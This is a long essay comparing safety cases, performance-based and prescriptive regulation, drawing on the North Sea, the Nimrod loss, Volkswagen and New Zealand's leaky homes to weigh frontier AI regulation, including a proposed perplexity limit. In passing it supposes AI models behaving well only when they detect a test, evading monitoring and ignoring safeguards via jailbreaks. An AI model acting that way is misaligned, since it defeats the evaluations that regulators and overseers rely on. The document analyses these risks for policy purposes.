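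These numbers are forecasts of what planned work would achieve, not measured reductions in deaths, and they came from companies that needed HSE to accept their cases. HSE acknowledged that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, but *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, a 1996 Oil & Gas Journal article from HSE's own offshore division, later cited the evaluation as estimating that risk "had been reduced by about 70% through the safety case regime".

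The same evaluation included surveys by Aberdeen University. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Of about 1,100 offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. The industry's compliance costs to the end of 1995 were between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion.

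Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure, because they happen often enough to count and can lead to disasters like Piper Alpha. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, found a statistically significant fall in leaks between 1995 and 2011 after allowing for the age, type and location of installations and other factors. Their data begin after the new regime did, so they could not compare it with the old one. Major and significant leaks also rose for part of that period, an increase that HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* set out to explain.

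In a 2020 UK government review, most respondents called safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. The respondents were companies, safety representatives and regulators who all worked within the system.

Along with changing the rules, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE and planned to raise the budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. According to Barrell, the offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, with a target of about 400. Platforms probably became safer, but a regulator with that much more money and staff might have achieved a good part of the improvement under the old rules. Wilkinson thought it was too early to judge the effect on major accidents because they are so rare.

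### What the argument assumes

The argument for safety cases assumes that regulators know less than developers, but regulators must still know enough to recognise a bad argument. Supporters can reply that finding a flaw in an argument takes less knowledge than designing the safeguards, and the offshore record offers some evidence for this. By March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems that they had to resolve before it could accept a case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. About 40% of a sample of its notes concerned the operators' analysis of hazards and risks. But HSE had dozens of specialist inspectors, and Wilkinson regards a competent, independent regulator with adequate legal powers as essential.

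The regulator assessing a safety case also needs the power to refuse it. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations that it had assessed by the 1995 deadline, but it accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements. Operators had good reason to do so because the alternative was shutting down. The EU's AI Office can act against a model but has no such approval step. Even a regulator with this power does not certify safety when it accepts a case. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe".

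Finally, the evidence has to be relevant to the claim. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the living quarters, and a numerical risk assessment concluded that no changes were necessary. According to Wilkinson, good engineering practice favored changes, and the platform got stronger blast walls and pipeline supports and an automatic system for releasing pressure. He thought such calculations sometimes went further than the data on equipment failures could support.

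There is even less data for AI. Buhl and colleagues illustrate what a developer might have to show with a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experience alone could not show that a developer had met this limit. Even 1,000 years without such an event would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the limit. The rest of the case has to come from reasoning about what the model can do and what would stop it from causing such an event.

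In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which a developer can test, if imperfectly. Once a model is capable enough, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for showing either. A model might also behave well in tests because it is being tested. They said that a developer that cannot make an adequate case for such a model should not deploy it.

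## The case that such rules invite weak arguments and capture

Outcome-based rules require someone to tell developers when their safety case is inadequate, and critics doubt that regulators will keep doing so. These critics expect firms to write weak arguments and regulators to accept them. Different critics have supplied different parts of this reasoning.

### How a vague standard could lead to capture

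Suppose a law requires AI models to have "adequate" filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and lets a regulator refuse models that fall short. The first developer to apply has a filter that blocked 96% of dangerous requests in a test. The law gives no figure, so the regulator has to decide whether 96% is enough. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a loosely specified standard gives more discretion to the regulator as well as to the firm. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as leaving similar room for different groups to negotiate what its abstract requirements mean.

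The developer writes the argument and picks the evidence, so it can make its system look safer than it is without stating anything false. A filter that blocks 93% of dangerous requests has about a 16% chance of blocking at least 96 in a test of 100. If the developer runs five such tests and reports only the best, the chance rises to about 59%. An official who knew about all five tests would not be misled. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) includes evaluation methods among the trade secrets that developers have legitimate reasons to protect.

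Suppose the official suspects that users could get past the filter by spreading their questions over many accounts. To refuse the model, she needs reasons that would survive an appeal, but nobody is likely to ask for her reasons if she approves it. The usage data that might confirm her suspicion is on the developer's servers.

This imbalance can make even an impartial regulator more lenient over time. Suppose it wrongly refuses ten developers and wrongly approves ten. Some of the refused developers will appeal and win. Nobody appeals against the approvals, because the developers are satisfied and the public seldom knows enough to object. Most of the uncorrected mistakes are therefore approvals, which later applicants can cite. A developer with a 94% filter can argue that it is hardly worse than the approved one at 96%, and the next developer, at 92%, can cite the one at 94%.

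By then the officials have spent years discussing filters with the developers' engineers, and may have come to share the engineers' view of which attacks are realistic. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which can happen long before a regulator reads any argument. Nine mentioned how companies manage information, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status.

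A regulator can interrupt this process by running its own test with 1,000 requests, in which a 93% filter would almost never score 96%. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that other high-stakes fields have found ways for regulators to verify information while keeping it confidential. Both remedies require a regulator with the staff and legal powers to use them.

### The Nimrod safety case

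Critics often fail to distinguish the claim that firms write weak arguments from the claim that regulators accept them. In the North Sea, HSE received many flawed safety cases but did not simply accept them. Regulators can also accept bad arguments for reasons other than capture, such as ignorance or overwork.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated at the government's request, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

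BAE Systems, which inherited the aircraft's design, wrote most of the safety case. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

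The Nimrod case is strong evidence that a bad safety case can get past two sets of reviewers, but it is weaker evidence of capture. QinetiQ's staff approved reports they had not read, so their approval does not show that they shared BAE's view of the fire hazard. The ministry was also BAE's customer and needed the aircraft for operations, whereas a regulator does not normally use the product it judges.

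In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, sometimes to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. Few of the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod knew that it had a safety case.

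Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard much the same about railways when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that it write them itself, with the help of air and ground crews, and rename them "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. In December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry later reviewed and rejected risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

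### Volkswagen and the limits of measurement

A numerical standard would settle what "adequate" means, but firms can exploit numbers too. Cary Coglianese's essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, describes four problems with performance standards: conflict, fraud and gaming, "teaching to the test", and tunnel vision.

Flexible standards can lead to lawsuits, though supporters sometimes expect them to make regulation less adversarial. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued many performance standards for emissions, and businesses and environmental groups have sued it over them.

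Volkswagen is Coglianese's main example of fraud. The EPA limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit, left the engineering to the manufacturer and relied on laboratory tests. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, also for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese explains that the cars' computers apparently detected when testers connected laboratory equipment. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but Volkswagen evaded the standard for seven years. The fraud was discovered because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

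Volkswagen evaded a numerical emissions limit because the EPA mistakenly trusted a test that the cars could detect. The cheating did not depend on a vague standard or a captured regulator. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test would create the same problem, even if nobody at the developer intended it. Manufacturers also manipulated fire tests of building products used on Grenfell Tower.

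A firm can also meet a standard honestly and still defeat its purpose, which Coglianese calls teaching to the test. For instance, a developer could train its filter on the types of request in the regulator's test and score very well, while users get dangerous answers by rephrasing their questions. The EPA faced a disputed case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but the EPA alleged that after some time on the road their computers adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead of low emissions. The manufacturers denied installing defeat devices and settled out of court.

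Tunnel vision occurs when regulators set a standard for one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another. US regulators once required containers for medicines and hazardous household products to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied with containers that adults also found hard to open, so some adults left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers. An AI filter could likewise block 99% of dangerous requests by refusing most questions about biology, including those from doctors.

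Coglianese accepts that these problems can arise under any kind of rule, but he thinks performance standards can make some of them more likely because they focus everyone's attention on the specified goal. He proposes monitoring more closely how firms use their freedom, rather than abandoning such standards.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts, is that arguing for a system's safety encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An honest engineer who has to show that a filter works may start with the attacks she designed it to stop, rather than the other attacks that someone trying to break it would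 start with.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. This bias affects how firms write their arguments and would exist even if every regulator were independent.

Peter Wilkinson, the offshore safety specialist who had reviewed British experience in 2002, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed that confirmation bias matters and said it was why Britain and Australia insisted that regulators rigorously challenge each case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) expects external reviewers to provide a similar check on AI developers. Outside challenge is a good answer to confirmation bias as long as the reviewers are competent and independent, so it doesn't address the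 worry about capture.

Wilkinson also disputed Leveson's statement that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". He found no source for it in her paper and said the North Sea data did not support it. But the data he cited, like the figures on leaks, began only after the safety case regime was in place. He had also spent ten years at HSE, part of that time developing the regime. He and Leveson agreed that there was little rigorous research on whether safety cases work.

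Leveson had compared safety cases with the US Navy's management of its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thought the Navy could use prescriptive rules because one organisation ran a fleet with only a few classes of vessel, while offshore platforms differed widely in design and ownership. Frontier AI is a little like the submarine fleet because it has few developers, but their products change much faster than submarines do.

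Critics also say that firms write safety cases only after finishing the design, when changes are expensive. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject this as a false premise, although they consider confirmation bias a credible concern. But the criticism fits AI rather well. Feakins and colleagues, who include Habli, find that research on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. A developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aerospace engineers also test their products, but they must show that they reduced the hazards throughout the design.

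Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety", Haddon-Cave's term for documents that merely confirm what their authors assumed. They blame poor practice and want developers to start the safety case during development and keep updating it. They also discuss the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues say a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

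### Exporting the North Sea model

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. Hopkins reports in *Explaining “Safety Case”* that a presidential commission then recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. Steinzor (2011) argued in *Lessons from the North Sea* that this approach was wrong for the United States.

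One of her objections was secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative could see a complete British safety case. Supporters of AI safety cases hope outsiders will challenge specific claims, which this secrecy prevented in Britain. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar difficulty by exempting verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests.

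Steinzor also thought Britain tolerated too much risk. HSE's guidance set the limit for a worker's risk of death at one in 1,000 per year. At that level, a platform with 200 workers would have one death every five years on average, but British law also requires operators to reduce risks further where reasonably practicable. Steinzor put the required spending at no more than $1.5 million per life saved, but the guidance she described multiplied a value of £1 million per life by six, giving £6 million, or about $9.5 million at the time.

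Her objection about staffing is harder to answer. The United States had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf. Britain had about one inspector for every three installations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). Matching that ratio in the Gulf would have required nearly 1,200 inspectors, about 20 times as many as there were. If the United States had adopted safety cases without those inspectors, operators would have submitted documents, often several hundred pages long, that few officials had time to challenge.

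Steinzor noted that BP, the company behind the Gulf disaster, had long operated under the North Sea system, and asked why it had not developed a better safety culture there. Her example is at most suggestive, because the British regime did not cover BP's Gulf operations. She preferred requiring the best available fail-safe technology, opening compliance documents to public scrutiny and imposing strong civil and criminal liability.

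### Capture under prescriptive rules

Prescriptive rules give little protection if inspectors are willing to approve everything. The American regime that failed in the Gulf was itself largely prescriptive. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes it as a system of prescription and inspection, supplemented by voluntary industry practices. The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that the agency in charge, the Minerals Management Service, had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from oil companies, and that inspection reports had become a rubber stamp.

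Companies can also influence a prescriptive rule while officials are writing it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators and regulators know too little about fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice, written with industry participation, grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional.

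Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influencing public debate and evading or contentiously interpreting existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their evidence is mainly about the politics of AI regulation and does not test whether officials would accept weak safety arguments, which few AI regulators have yet had the power to refuse.

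A company that influences the drafting of a rule may get a lasting advantage, but outsiders can read the rule and campaign against it. Under a vague standard, the company can try to influence the regulator again with every new model, and much of their discussion may be confidential.

Dickinson would avoid both by relying mostly on general law, such as negligence and fraud, which courts apply to everyone. This law is often as vague as the word "adequately", so he evidently does not see vagueness as the main cause of capture. A judge hears many kinds of dispute and may never see the same AI developer twice, whereas a specialist regulator would deal with the same few companies for years. But a negligence case normally reaches a judge only after someone has suffered harm.

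## The case for broad goals backed by specific rules and close oversight

Supporters and critics of safety cases mostly argue about what kind of rule a government should write. Other researchers think the kind of rule matters less than who applies it, what they know, and how soon they find out about problems. For AI, this view has led to a proposal to start with broad goals under close oversight and add specific rules as knowledge grows.

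### Accountability for results

May treats the rule as one part of a regulatory regime that also includes the benchmarks for compliance, the penalties, and everyday choices such as how often inspectors visit and how readily they accept an unusual design. Two governments could therefore adopt the same functional requirement and end up with very different buildings.

Performance-based rules require inspectors to hold builders accountable for results, which can be expensive to observe and sometimes impossible to predict. May therefore calls this accountability the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation. Inspectors enforcing prescriptive rules instead hold builders accountable for whatever is easy to see, such as the thickness of a board, even when it has little to do with safety. May still does not blame New Zealand's leaky homes on the form of the rule, because similar leaks had occurred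 elsewhere under prescriptive codes.

May also discusses American meat inspection. In 1993, an E. coli outbreak at a restaurant chain killed four children. From 1997, the federal government required meat and poultry plants to identify and control the points where contamination could enter. It backed this management-based rule with a test of results for one kind of bacteria, in which government laboratories checked samples for Salmonella against an enforceable limit. Scientists did not yet have the data to support such a limit for E. coli, so plants did their own testing and inspectors mainly checked that they had. Many inspectors also lacked the training in microbiology to judge a plant's controls. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until summer 2002, and inspectors did not act. The company then recalled 19 million pounds of beef after an E. coli outbreak.

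Inspectors under the old system relied on sight and smell and could not detect the bacteria, so the recall does not show that the old system was better. But an AI auditor who confirms only that a developer ran the tests in its own plan is limited in much the same way as those inspectors.

Officials can also be reluctant to state the result they want, which makes it hard to hold anyone to that result. May cites a 1996 survey of American officials who helped write building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life.

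### Regulation as an experiment

In *Best Practice Regulation* (2011), Mumford, a New Zealand government official, argues that every new regulatory regime is an experiment, because nobody can predict how it will work in all circumstances. Mumford thought such an experiment needed an agreed description of good regulation, prompt feedback about what was happening in practice, and people able and willing to act on that feedback.

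He then asked how officials in the mid-1990s would have judged the 1991 building regime against a list of good regulatory practice that New Zealand's Treasury drew up later. They would probably have been happy with its flexibility and its support for economic growth. But they should have been worried that nobody had formally assessed the risks of new kinds of cladding, that there was no robust system for learning how new materials performed on real buildings, and that the people approving designs lacked the necessary expertise.

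This is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning, although Mumford acknowledges that he had the benefit of hindsight. He also doubts that the exercise would have revealed a significant problem with accountability, the weakness May considers most important.

Mumford's longer study, *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, says the missing knowledge used to come from expert committees, which changed building standards gradually under the old codes, through trial and error. The 1991 reform moved decisions to councils, certifiers and designers, but no new institution collected what they learned. Mumford suggests treating new technologies as explicit experiments. Where that is impossible, he thinks high-risk areas may have to return to gradual change and accept slower innovation.

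An AI developer could run such an experiment by giving a new model to a few hundred vetted users and widening access only after studying what they did with it. This would help more with frequent, small harms than with a rare catastrophe or a model that caused harm inside the company before release.

### When to use principles and when to use rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply similar thinking to frontier AI. They contrast a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, with a principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Their "principles" include both performance-based and management-based requirements. They see rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and would decide separately how specific each requirement should be.

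A specific rule makes sense when experts understand what causes the harm and how to prevent it. American guidelines for biological laboratories, for example, even specify where to put handwashing sinks. If the risk is poorly understood, a rule that detailed may impose costs for no benefit. When the risk changes quickly, any specific rule should come from the body that can update it most easily, which is rarely the legislature.

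Regulators without the relevant expertise should not write detailed rules. But a firm that profits from a risk that falls on other people may interpret a broad principle in its own favour, and the government then needs either a more specific rule or considerable oversight.

Schuett and colleagues reviewed nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023 and concluded that most requirements should stay fairly abstract for now, with some exceptions. Governments could already specify what kinds of information developers must report. To prevent misuse, a standards body could specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks (ways of getting it to ignore its safeguards) and let the developer choose the technique.

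They would therefore start with a broad duty, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely monitor how developers met it. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a model, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments would urgently build their own expertise and add rules as good practices emerged.

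Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice and say that anyone who rejects one of them might prefer more rules. Two of the assumptions are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise. Together these create a problem, because until the regulator catches up, there could be nobody able to tell whether a developer had met a broad goal, roughly as with New Zealand's builders in the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues agree with safety-case supporters that judging a practice is easier than designing one, and add that regulators can call on independent experts in the meantime.

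### What governments have done since

The EU has come closest to this plan. The AI Act sets a broad duty, the Code of Practice adds detail, and a regulator can order changes. California and New York mostly left out the broad goal, and the Trump administration has reviewed models against a standard it has not published.

None of these governments has set a specific level of safety that every frontier model must reach. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a specific limit on capability instead.

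### A limit on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order.

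Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November and proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

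The proposal combines a specific rule with a broad goal. The perplexity score would determine when a developer had to stop, but someone would still have to decide whether its safeguards were "sufficient", a word about as vague as "adequately" in B4(1). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

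#### What the number makes easier to check

An auditor with access to a model could calculate the model's perplexity on an agreed text without judging the developer's argument. The auditor could also do this early, before reinforcement learning and long before release.

Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which the computing thresholds in existing laws do not capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, which evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity a much better measure than computing alone for this reason, but was unsure it was exactly the right one.

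Comparisons between companies are harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it an overall probability of about one in a million. If one model divides the passage into ten tokens and the other into five, their perplexities are 4 and 16. Measuring per character on a common text would remove this difference. For now, each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, attributes this point to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

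#### What the number misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The largest is that loss does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

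Mowshowitz finds the same gap over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, so a limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would probably have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If this held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

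Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training methods to make its loss look worse, with almost no downside and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights Kaplan's further point that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

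Zuccollo, Hensen and Yeabsley argue in *Weathertight Buildings and Performance-based Regulation* that performance-based rules work best when regulators can observe the indicator directly and it is closely connected to their goal. Regulators can observe a model's perplexity directly, but it is rather weakly connected to their goal. The same was true of Class 0, an English fire rating for the surfaces of building products, which showed little about how a whole wall would burn.

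Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger but are harder to check. The result of a test for evading monitoring depends on who designs the test and whether the model performs at its full ability. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, so neither is a neutral judge of which measure should restrict them both.

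A regulator could use more than one measure. It could require every developer to report perplexity on a common text, and fully review any model that crossed a threshold on either perplexity or capability after training. The o3 model might not have crossed the perplexity threshold, but its capability score could still have triggered a review. This approach would fit the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who think reporting rules can already be specific while most other requirements should stay broad.

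### Objections from both sides

Critics of performance-based rules can object that if defenders require "good oversight" and treat every failure as a sign that oversight was poor, no failure could count against their theory. May's account of New Zealand strengthens this objection. He thought the government could have checked buildings properly but did not want to spend the money, because it wanted a smaller state and lighter burdens on firms. A government that adopts flexible rules for those reasons is likely to underfund inspectors too.

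The best reply is to say in advance how much oversight is enough. American nuclear inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on baseline inspections at a typical two-reactor plant, roughly the work of three full-time staff. A legislature could set a minimum like this for AI before relying on a broad duty. Meeting the minimum would not guarantee good judgment, though. When the nuclear regulator began to focus its oversight on the greatest risks, 60% of the staff who answered questions about the change thought it would reduce safety margins.

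People who favour safety cases worry instead that specific rules will keep bad practices in place. For several years, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. Schuett and colleagues cite later research suggesting that directly changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour may work better. A rule requiring the older method would have slowed the change. An industry can also settle on a practice because it is cheap, and a regulator may then mistake it for the best one.

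Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and moved towards principles from the 1990s. But Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry, whereas AI regulators know less. If AI regulators write specific rules, an expiry date on each one would at least force them to check whether it still works.

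### Where the three views disagree

We can use the building failures to test these views, which lead to different answers to four questions. The table simplifies the views, and some people, such as Haddon-Cave, hold parts of more than one.

| Question | Supporters of safety cases | Critics | Those who stress the wider system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the building failures? | Nobody demanded a proper argument or tested it | Vague standards let weak arguments through | Checkers lacked expertise and news of problems travelled slowly, which could undermine any type of rule |
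| Can regulators trust the evidence? | Yes, if competent outsiders challenge it | Often not, because the firm selects it | Only if they keep comparing it with what happens in use |
| Who should check? | A regulator that can refuse, or licensed private regulators | Inspectors applying specific requirements, or the courts | A well-staffed public regulator, helped by independent third parties |
| Can repair work? | Yes, with better arguments and tougher review | Not for long, if firms keep their influence over the checkers | Yes, if officials keep monitoring the system and adjusting it |

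## New Zealand's leaky homes: did the form of the rule cause the failure?

New Zealand's leaky homes support critics of performance-based codes less than they first appear to. A performance-based code replaced the country's prescriptive bylaws on 1 January 1993, and within ten years owners were finding rot in thousands of new houses. Mumford regards the regime as a uniquely pure application of the approach, because other countries' building rules stayed fairly prescriptive. But similar leaks occurred in places that had kept prescriptive rules, and a vague standard only partly explains why New Zealand's councils approved the walls.

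### How the walls failed

From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand's larger cities. They had flush plaster walls, balconies and no eaves, and the style allowed a larger house on an expensive plot, as Layton points out in *Regulating the Building Industry*.

These houses usually had monolithic cladding, a continuous-looking surface of stucco, fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame. Many of the walls had no drainage cavity, the narrow gap behind the cladding that lets water run out and the wall dry. Wind drove rain in through cracked joints, around windows and where handrails pierced the tops of balcony walls, and the water stayed inside the walls. From 1995 the framing was often untreated timber, which is especially prone to rot.

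*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes how separate decisions, made for different reasons, gradually removed a conventional house's defences against water damage. A cavity might have saved a wall without eaves, and treated timber might have helped a wall without a cavity last longer. Even the people who warned about individual changes did not fully foresee how the combined changes could damage a whole building.

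In February 2002 the Building Industry Authority, the national body responsible for the code, appointed three people to investigate. Their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes houses where substantial parts of the frame had rotted within two years of construction. Many builders did not understand flashings, the strips that lead water away from joints, and some left them out even around windows. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and often nobody took charge of the junctions between one firm's work and the next.

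Town planning rules contributed too. They limited how much building a plot could hold and how close it could come to the boundary, so developers left off the eaves to fit in more floor space. These rules were prescriptive and separate from the building code.

### What the code said about rain

The functional requirement was "adequate" resistance to moisture from outside. A performance criterion added that walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness, or damage to building elements". A rotten wall plainly fails this demanding standard, but the standard doesn't help an official predict from drawings whether a wall will rot.

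Officials might have looked for help in the acceptable solution, the prescriptive part of the code, but it hardly covered the new claddings. It concentrated on individual products and included little about how a whole wall keeps water out. It also misled builders with a clause that accepted proprietary seals and sealants as a way to weatherproof joints. Builders widely treated this as the minimum standard, whatever the rest of the wall was like, and Hunn and colleagues saw much damage where they had relied on sealant.

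The verification method had just nine lines on the windows, doors and cladding of houses, most of them about its façade test.

The same code was also performance-based for structural strength, but there the acceptable solutions were highly prescriptive and the verification methods gave detailed criteria for judging other designs. People told Hunn and colleagues that the moisture clauses were so vague that officials shied away from them and put their effort into checking structure instead. A performance-based code can therefore give inspectors something definite to check, as New Zealand's did for structure but barely did for moisture.

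### What councils took as proof

Most of the new claddings were alternative solutions, so councils had to be satisfied "on reasonable grounds" that they met the code. Hunn and colleagues found that approval had become "too easy" for cladding, although designers often complained that councils made it hard to get alternative solutions approved.

Councils relied heavily on appraisals, which are technical opinions on a product from an outside organisation. The main supplier was the Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ), which had appraised about 26 cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific testing during these appraisals for rain getting through the building's outer shell. The certificates they reviewed did not mention the façade test set out in the verification method.

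A typical certificate stated that the product would meet the code, or contribute to meeting it, if "used, designed, installed and maintained" as the certificate required. Hunn and colleagues thought this condition removed any assurance the certificate might have given. Councils needed to know whether ordinary builders would install the product well enough, and what would happen to the wall if they did not. A developer's safety case for an AI model would have the same gap if it showed that a filter works when customers configure it correctly but gave no evidence that they do.

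The Building Act provided for a stricter check. A manufacturer could apply to the Building Industry Authority for accreditation, and councils then had to accept the product. By 2002 the Authority had accredited 11 products, none of them claddings. Several cladding manufacturers had applied without enough evidence and then let their applications lapse. Others thought the process was slow and expensive and had no commercial benefit, which is understandable because councils usually accepted an appraisal.

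Councils lacked the resources to investigate further, and their lawyers advised that an appraisal should count as reasonable grounds. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly. The Act did not require any inspections during construction. When Hunn and colleagues asked why so few officials looked at a wall before the cladding went on, several people replied that the market rate for inspection fees would not cover it.

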